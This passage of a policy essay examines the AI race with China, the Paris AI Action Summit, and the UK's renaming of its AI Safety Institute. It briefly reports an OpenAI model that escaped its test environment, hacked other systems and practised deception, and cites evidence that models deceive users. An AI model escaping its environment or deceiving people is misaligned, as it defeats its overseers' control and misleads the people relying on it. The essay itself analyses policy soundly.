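A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The US could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the US would have no reason to race. So large a project is unlikely to stay secret, and if China expected to win, the contest would be too close to leave the safety margin that Aschenbrenner hoped for. The US would also lose its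 lead if Chinese spies could steal the research, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

Loss of control also becomes more likely. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have as much of an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful project could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

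They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. With their illustrative payoffs, where higher numbers are better, the game looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and what each country does depends on what it expects the other to do. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman want the two countries to build confidence through verified limits on superintelligence projects.

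The weakest assumption is that winning is worth only 2. A government that felt sure of controlling its superintelligence might value winning at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma after all. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep such a treaty without the threat of force, and they consider the means of verifying it inadequate.

If expectations decide the outcome, talk of a race can help to start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality in his book chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026). Even *Situational Awareness* offers some support for his doubts, since Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party probably did not yet take AGI entirely seriously. An American Manhattan Project would probably have changed that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*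 (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman still argue from national security themselves, calling the race a threat to the survival of the states that take part. Their objection applies to Aschenbrenner's plan and to Amodei's hopes for a lasting lead, but much less to MAIM, which would slow both sides down.

### Secrecy, defence contracts and risks without an enemy

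Security agencies can keep secrets, which helps protect model weights but hinders open research. Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with knowledge split among teams. Outside scientists could hardly check a claim that such a project had solved misalignment. Aschenbrenner replied that perhaps only dozens of people at each company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that gradual measures now would do less harm than a crackdown later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI inspectors could one day check a rival's facility and report only whether it was obeying the rules. Neither proposal would let independent researchers study the models, and by 2026 much American testing was classified.

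The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected instead to the safety standards that AI developers set for themselves. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West contrast these standards with the risk thresholds that engineers developed for nuclear systems during the Cold War, which set how much danger a society will accept. Governments have agreed on no such thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have used looser standards in their place, a practice they call "safety revisionism". The institute says this makes it seem normal to use untested and unreliable systems in defence and critical infrastructure.

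This criticism does not depend on any view about superintelligence, because an AI system that picks the wrong target is dangerous even if it will never escape anyone's control. Khlaaf got a concrete example in September 2026, when The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had contracted AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. The contracts cited the companies' expertise as the reason, while Khlaaf called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Both positions have merit, since few outsiders know enough about unreleased models to make such forecasts.

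The remaining objection is that a security framing may neglect harms that no enemy causes. In the week of the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The main security texts do cover these harms. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, describe how people could lose control by handing one decision after another to AI to save time. But the compulsory government tests they propose would check safeguards against misuse, such as getting help with weapons. An official could therefore adopt those tests and tighten export controls while leaving misalignment to the companies.

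When Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, he compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if poorly designed or operated. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without evidence of hostile intent.

### Does the security argument persuade people?

The evidence for the strategy is thin, and most of it concerns voters, although the strategy was aimed largely at officials. The most direct comparison, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), does not favour it. The report covers a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The questions described different policies, so the 19-point gap does not measure the effect of the word "security" alone. In the same survey,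 86% of respondents, including 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so an appeal to foreign threats was evidently not needed to win conservative support for human control.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 respondents. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results support the advocates' suspicion that talk of extinction puts people off, but they point to everyday harms as the alternative.

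Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports similar results from focus groups in July and August 2026. The firm found that one sequence of arguments for guardrails worked with conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception, before ending with future catastrophes. Focus groups cannot show how large an effect is, but the example weakens one of the original reasons for talking about misuse, because by 2026 advocates could also point to a real case of an AI system getting out of control.

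Mentioning China may even weaken support for AI restrictions. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could have this effect, although rapid development remained a minority position. Other polls suggest that the effect is limited. In a mid-2024 poll reported by TIME, 50% of voters wanted the US to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions on every country, and 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

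These polls measure which option people prefer when offered a choice, but not whether an argument changed their minds. An earlier GovAI study, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, used a better design. It randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments, including one for staying ahead of China and one about the dangers of an arms race. A similar experiment could describe the same testing programme as safety to some people and as security to others, ideally including congressional staff.

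## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first, at Bletchley Park, had focused on safety. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the US and the UK refused to sign the final declaration. Three days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both admirers and critics of the summit have treated it as the point where governments turned away from AI safety.

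### The three weeks before

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so in Executive Order 14148, a long list of repeals, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The repeal ended Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect test results from the developers of the largest models.

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify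 anything that might obstruct the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

Executive Order 14179 uses the word "safe" only in citing the title of Biden's order. The only fault Trump wanted to keep out of AI systems was political bias, and he said they had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention the US institute, but NIST had set it up at Biden's direction, so the review could cover its work. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from that December, Trump attributed the repeal of Biden's policy to Executive Order 14179, although he had repealed it in a separate January order three days earlier.

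The same month, DeepSeek made R1 freely available. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that shares in Nvidia, the American chip designer, fell 17% after rising more than tenfold in two years. A strong Chinese model that anyone could download made it harder to argue that the US had time for caution, and it probably encouraged governments that hoped to catch up.

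The Trump administration then dropped staff of the US AI Safety Institute, who had tested frontier models for the government, from its delegation to Paris. On 7 February, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled planned trips by officials from the Homeland Security and Commerce departments, including the institute's representatives. Vice President JD Vance would lead the delegation, joined by Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science office.

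### From Bletchley to Paris

The French hosts had shifted the summit's focus away from safety well before Vance arrived. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the three meetings, and the table draws mainly on its figures.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
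| Main subjects | Severe risks from advanced AI | Severe risks, with safety commitments from companies | Investment, jobs, culture, the environment, access for poorer countries |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

The British had capped their summit at 100 people from 30 countries, most of which were advanced in AI. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Many of these countries build no frontier models, and the energy AI consumes or the jobs it changes may well matter more to them than whether a model can deceive its testers. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) described the new agenda as a "wider lens" that took in climate, income inequality and bias. A guide by AFNU (2025), a French association that supports the United Nations, lists the future of work as the second of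 the programme's five themes.

President Emmanuel Macron also had commercial reasons. He wanted to present France as Europe's leader in AI, and he announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in the country. He promoted French nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres, adapting one of Trump's slogans to "plug baby, plug". A summit about catastrophe would have made it harder to attract investors. Macron defined a European model for AI by intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS notes that EU policy since 2020 had rested on fundamental rights and trustworthiness instead.

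France kept trust in its position on AI, which its Foreign Ministry summed up as inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy. Macron told the closing session that he favoured cutting red tape but that some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they considered unreliable. This is a commercial argument for safety, and ordinary reliability would mostly satisfy it.

### What Vance said

Vance spoke on 11 February, on his first trip abroad as vice president. He began the 15-minute speech, transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), by saying that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and that it should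 create jobs for American workers.

Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that large companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors, so politicians should check who benefits. His warning has some merit, since a big company can afford lawyers and a startup often cannot. But the threshold for Biden's reporting duty was so high that it would have affected few of the startups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect.

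Near the end he added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Few reports quoted this qualification, and he gave no example of a concern that should remain.

Vance's example of ideological bias was image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that AI systems developed in the US would never restrict citizens' free speech. Earlier in the speech he had criticised two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy. He argued that protecting a child from an online predator was very different from stopping adults from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Republicans had made the same complaint about Biden's order, and Vance now directed it at allies. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments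 putting more pressure on its technology companies.

Vance also said that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He said the US would protect its AI and chips from theft and block adversaries' access to dangerous capabilities. He named no country, but he mentioned cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

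This was security in the sense of rivalry between states. Vance did not mention terrorists, biological weapons or loss of control, and he never used the phrase "AI security". He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which he called dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse but not for misalignment, because a system with aims of its own would be dangerous in anybody's hands.

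### The declaration and the two refusals

The final document, called the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, runs to 799 words by the count of the columnist Parmy Olson. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commit themselves to six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
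- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- shaping the future of work for the better;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- coordinating international governance.

The signatories welcomed a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. In their one short paragraph on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The signatories included China, India, Japan, Canada and all 27 EU member states.

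The US did not sign the declaration and declined to say why, the Law Gazette reported. Axios had reported on 10 February that the US was unlikely to sign. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Those objections fit Trump's January order. Vance did not discuss the declaration in his speech.

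A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). In July a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

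The complaint about national security was accurate, since the declaration hardly addressed the subject. The signatories limited it to civil uses of AI, in a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). According to the note, previous summits had taken the same approach, yet they had still concentrated on severe risks. France could have included terrorism or cybercrime without discussing military uses of AI.

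It is hard to say whether national security was Britain's real reason for refusing to sign. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. An omission is also an odd reason to reject a declaration, since a government can sign and then ask for more. Reporters suspected that Britain was following the US, which Downing Street denied, saying it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Yet City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that on the Monday, after the American objections had become public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the US an "unignorable force" while saying that Britain was still negotiating. Both motives may have played a part. If the government wanted to stay close to Washington, it could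 hardly have adopted the American objections to diversity and the environment, so national security gave it a reason of its own.

### The safety report and the reactions

About a week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and nearly 100 other experts published the first International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned it after Bletchley to review the scientific evidence, and it covered both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The Paris declaration did not mention it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the organisers "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room, and that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Presentations on security threats and on companies' safety plans took place in hotels around the city.

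The experts had plenty of listeners in Paris. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, and Bengio seemed to be at many of them. Many companies had written the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the official event, where they showed new products instead.

The harshest comments came early, because the news site Transformer had obtained a draft of the declaration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by the blogger Zvi, called the text a betrayal of the previous two summits. It also quoted another safety advocate, Daniel Eth, who thought the US should refuse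 to sign if the text really avoided weapons and loss of control. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore wanted the US not to sign, as Trump's administration decided for nearly opposite reasons.

Other researchers were glad to hear less about extinction. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley but still considered the summit a missed opportunity. Amba Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, had hoped for a public-interest vision of AI and feared that the "false urgency" of an arms race would eclipse it.

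Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity, in a statement published by Anthropic. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to address keeping democracies ahead of autocracies, the security risks of AI, and the disruption of labour markets. He counted both terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting on their own as security risks, citing the safety report and Anthropic's evidence that models can deceive their users. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure these dangers. On a podcast soon afterwards, he predicted that some people at the conference were "going to look like fools" within a couple of years (Reece, 2025).

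Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, was happier and praised Vance for a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

### Was Paris the turning point?

On the day Vance gave the speech, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited it with changing the worldwide debate. An article on the trade site eTrade for all lists the end of Bletchley's focus on risk as one of the summit's achievements. But the chronology makes it hard to treat either the speech or the summit as the cause of the shift.

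The French text was finished before Vance spoke. Transformer's leaked draft dates from 30 January, and the EU circulated the statement to its members on 7 February. Transformer reported that the final version was identical to the draft. The French priorities predated the text. In November 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) was already urging France to keep AI safety as the summit's "niche", which suggests that campaigners could see safety losing its place on the agenda.

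In the US, the election mattered far more than the summit. Republicans had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order. Trump repealed it, ordered the review and removed the institute's staff from the delegation before Vance flew to Paris.

The British case is less clear, because the institute was renamed so soon afterwards. But the institute had emphasised national security since May 2024, and a government does not usually choose a new name and remit for a public body in three days. Ministers were also pursuing a growth policy that included special zones for AI data centres. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal to sign was perhaps more a matter of rhetoric and signals to markets and trade partners than a major change in policy. It noted that Labour had recently introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and had promised legal limits on the most powerful systems.

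The three governments also turned towards different priorities. Macron emphasised investment and inclusion instead of safety, Vance emphasised opportunity, and only the British objected that the summit had neglected security. The summit is stronger evidence that the Bletchley consensus had broken down than that governments had agreed on a replacement.

Before the summit, allies could regard Trump's orders as domestic policy. Vance told them in person that the US would resist foreign rules for its technology companies, which made regulating AI in Europe riskier. Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, both promised less bureaucracy there, but they had their own economic reasons, so it is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed.

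Governments also lost a regular meeting on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had valued the summits as the one forum where all the major governments, including China's, discussed the subject. In Paris, China signed a declaration that barely covered safety, and the US did not sign it. India had agreed to host the next summit, but some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

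## The UK institute's change of name, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The news had leaked the day before, when Axios (2025) reported the new name and a statement in which Kyle called AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress".

Kyle and his department explained the change in four texts: a press release and a speech in Munich, both on 14 February, and a written statement to Parliament and a letter to a House of Commons committee, both on 24 February. None of these is a law, and the institute itself had no statutory basis, although in January the government had been planning to give it one, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Ministers could therefore change the institute's remit by describing it differently, so the differences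 between the four texts matter. In the press release, the government treated AI as a tool that criminals and enemies might use. In the speech, Kyle also warned that people might lose control of it.

### The institute's new tasks

The most concrete addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. One of its subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the amount of such material reported by the Internet Watch Foundation had quadrupled in a year. The government had just announced plans to outlaw AI tools optimised for making it. Kyle also described thieves who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call. Cybercrime had been in the institute's remit since 2023, but the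 joint team with the Home Office brought its researchers closer to everyday policing.

The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which could help to develop either medicines or weapons. Kyle spoke of this in Munich as a future collaboration, but in his letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) described it as work the institute's scientists were already doing, so the collaboration may have been less new than his speech made it sound.

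Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models from any country, whether closed or open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open model the month before, and Kyle mentioned DeepSeek at the start of his speech. He did not name China when he gave the instruction, but he had just praised American companies for taking security risks seriously.

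An institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate can still download an open model and test it without permission. If the developer of a closed model refuses to help, the institute can test only the version sold to the public. Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Only three months earlier, the British and American institutes had published a summary of their first joint tests.

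### What Kyle said would not change

In the press release, the UK government quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". It also called the announcement a "reset", and said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of its approach to AI. Ten days later, in his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that national security would "continue to be a driving principle". He seems to have wanted credit for changing the institute's direction without admitting that its earlier direction had been different.

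The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, supported him by saying that its focus had been on security from the start. This is largely true of the tests it ran on new models, as the joint tests of 2024 showed. Even a critic, Bhatti, accepted the point in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, writing that the institute had always focused primarily on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. Bhatti's think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted the institute to promote the use of AI instead.

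Hogarth's claim is less convincing for the remit as a whole. As The Independent recalled in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak had founded the institute to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Meyer (2025) pointed out in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had even invited grant applications on such social harms. The government now excluded bias and freedom of speech from the remit by name. Hogarth was also using "security" in its new sense, because in 2023 the government had treated weapons and cybercrime as matters of safety.

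### Misuse and loss of control in the four texts

Kyle and his department did not settle on a remit defined by hostile actors or on one defined by severity of harm.

| Text | Harms that people cause with AI | Harms from AI systems themselves | Definition that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | None | Hostile actors |
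| Munich speech, 14 February | The same, plus help with planning violence | AI undermining human control; loss of control "catastrophic" | Severity |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The same as in the press release | A warning about future risks from the models | Hostile actors now, perhaps severity later |
| Written statement, 24 February | The same as in the press release | The same warning, with a role for the institute | Severity, though all the examples are misuse |

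Every example the government's press release gave of "the most serious risks" has a human culprit. One of them is fraud, and a single case of fraud rarely endangers a country. A remit based on severity alone would probably not include fraud while leaving out an AI system that escapes its operators.

In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. The Paris declaration had ignored the report that same week. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "must be avoided at all costs". Bengio and colleagues' report had classified loss of control as a malfunction. Kyle treated it as a national security issue, so a misaligned AI agent would concern a security institute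 even if no hostile person was using it.

Kyle repeated the warning about the models themselves on 24 February, almost word for word, but left out AGI and catastrophe. In the written statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission", which gives it some responsibility for these risks. The letter did not include that sentence, so Onwurah could have read its warning as a general remark about the future.

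All four texts are unclear about ordinary mistakes. An AI agent might, for example, misread an instruction and cut off part of a power grid, even though nobody intended a blackout and the agent had no unusual aim. Kyle did mention critical infrastructure, but only in connection with risks from "the models themselves", which may or may not include simple errors. The Center for AI Policy complained about this gap on the day of the announcement, citing water management, electricity grids and financial markets as examples. It compared a focus on misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the plane.

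Many commentators relied on the press release. Meyer's article, first published the evening before the speech, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would now concentrate on cyber threats, although Kyle had put chemical and biological weapons first. As late as November 2025, the legal scholar Rachovitsa (2025) wrote in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the British and American institutes focused only on security risks, defined as external threats and malicious actors. This definition is close to the engineers' definition of AI security but narrower than Kyle's.

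The texts may differ because of their audiences, since newspaper readers know what fraud is but loss of control takes some explaining. The speech was a better guide than the press release to the institute's later work, which included research on both loss of control and alignment, as Geoffrey Irving recounts in *Reflections on AISI*. Ministers also kept using the word "safety". In July 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government had formed the AI Security Institute because safety in AI was very important. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the same department, still described the institute's field as "AI safety".

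### The reasons Kyle gave

Kyle said in Munich that the change would bring the institute into line with "what most people would expect" of it. He made the same point to Onwurah, and cited no survey either time. People may well expect a state institute to put terrorism before biased chatbots. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Independent that neglecting risks like bias could turn the public against AI, and he could point to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

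Kyle also argued that security would help AI spread, because businesses use only technologies they trust. This is a good reason to test AI systems but a weaker reason to prefer the word "security", since a hospital buying an AI system wants to know whether it works at least as much as whether a terrorist could misuse it.

National security is the stated motive with the most evidence behind it. According to Kyle, AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and every model the institute tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. The new work with the Home Office and the defence laboratory fits this motive. So does the later appointment of Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). The discoveries Kyle cited justify more work on weapons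 and hacking, but the institute made them while it was still called a safety institute and could have done the extra work under either name.

### Growth, Washington and self-protection

Observers therefore looked for other motives, one of which was economic growth. A month before the renaming, the government had published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford. Clifford recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, speeding up planning approval for data centres in "AI Growth Zones", and backing British companies at the frontier of AI. The government presented the renaming as part of the same effort. The title of the press release included the words "unleash growth", and Kyle said the changes would help to "grow the economy".

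Yet Clifford had not treated safety as an obstacle to growth. He listed British leadership on AI safety among the country's strengths and wanted the government to "support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, including its research on "foundational safety". He also recommended expanding its grants for research on the safety of AI in wider society. The word "safety" appears in the January Action Plan as early as Kyle's own foreword, where he boasted of Britain's leadership on AI safety, although TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated a claim that the plan never mentioned the word. The growth agenda can explain why Kyle sold the renaming as good for business, but it cannot explain why he dropped the word "safety" only a month after that foreword.

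Between those two dates, Donald Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1 and JD Vance spoke in Paris. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its strategy to fit better with the US, and Meyer wrote of "lockstep" with Trump. As some evidence for this, Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reported that Politico had found several wording changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech.

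Rachovitsa also noticed that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials, and saw this as part of an attempt by both governments to erase the vocabulary of AI safety. But Clifford had already used "societal resilience" to describe the institute's research in the Action Plan, a week before Trump's inauguration, which weakens the example.

The delay to a planned AI bill is better evidence that ministers had Washington in mind. In November 2024 Kyle had promised a law within a year that would oblige companies to honour their voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that anonymous Labour sources had since told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. The department replied that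 it still intended to legislate.

Onwurah publicly criticised this delay in March 2025. Her committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. On 12 March, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published Kyle's letter about the renaming as *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

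Kyle's position differed from the American one, however. In Paris, Vance never mentioned loss of control, which Kyle called catastrophic three days later. The government had probably planned the joint team with the Home Office before Vance spoke, though it had known since November that Trump would be president. A wish to stay close to Washington is therefore a plausible reason for the new name and its timing, but it explains much less about the institute's work.

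Kyle may also have wanted to protect the institute. "Safety" had become a partisan word in the US, where some people associated it with emotional harm, as the Center for AI Policy observed. Even before Trump's return, a House committee had approved a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte to replace the US AI Safety Institute with a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Five days after the Munich speech, news broke that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, including staff of the US institute, according to Fortune (2025).

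The UK institute depended on American companies for access to their unreleased models, and a name that annoyed the White House could have made those companies less willing to cooperate. Parts of Kyle's speech read like a defence against White House suspicion. He insisted that the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians", and that their tests were no barrier to market access. But he never said that the name was changed to protect the institute, and the evidence for that motive is only circumstantial.

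The new name made cooperation easier to describe once the Americans had also dropped "safety" from their institute's name. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, the two governments gave their renamed institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation".

### How outside experts replied

Some advocates of AI safety cared little about the name. In *UK AI Safety Institute eliminates safety from its name*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". Carson considered safety and security inseparable. Bhatti thought the government should have gone much further and created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She thought countries such as China, France and the US had moved on to adopting AI, while Britain had only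 drawn attention to how little its institute mattered.

Birtwistle feared that a "more pared back approach" would fail to address harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute, and said it was unclear who would now deal with them. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department were responsible for bias and for the safe adoption of AI across the economy.

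Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, was more worried about the defence laboratory. AI companies were starting to supply frontier models for national security. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but warned that superficial tests could lead to the systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

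### The agreement with Anthropic

On the same day, the government announced such a partnership with Anthropic. Kyle and Dario Amodei had signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. They agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to look for further projects in science, support for startups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would also share data on how people use its models at work. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not commit the government to buying anything.

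Kyle and Amodei also agreed that Anthropic and the institute would continue their joint research on the capabilities and "security risks" of AI systems. Kyle's department was therefore responsible for testing Anthropic's models while it hoped to use them in public services. A new Sovereign AI unit handled the partnership, so the institute's testers did not have to negotiate with a company whose models they were examining. But the unit and the testers reported to the same minister, who planned similar agreements with other leading AI companies. The arrangement may not have influenced any test, but it gives the department a reason to prefer favourable results, the kind of pressure Khlaaf had in mind.

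The department later expanded the partnership, choosing Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Clifford, who had written the Action Plan, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. Onwurah wrote to ask how the government had assessed the conflict of interest before agreeing to let him hold both roles, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

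## How bias, fairness and free speech left the remit

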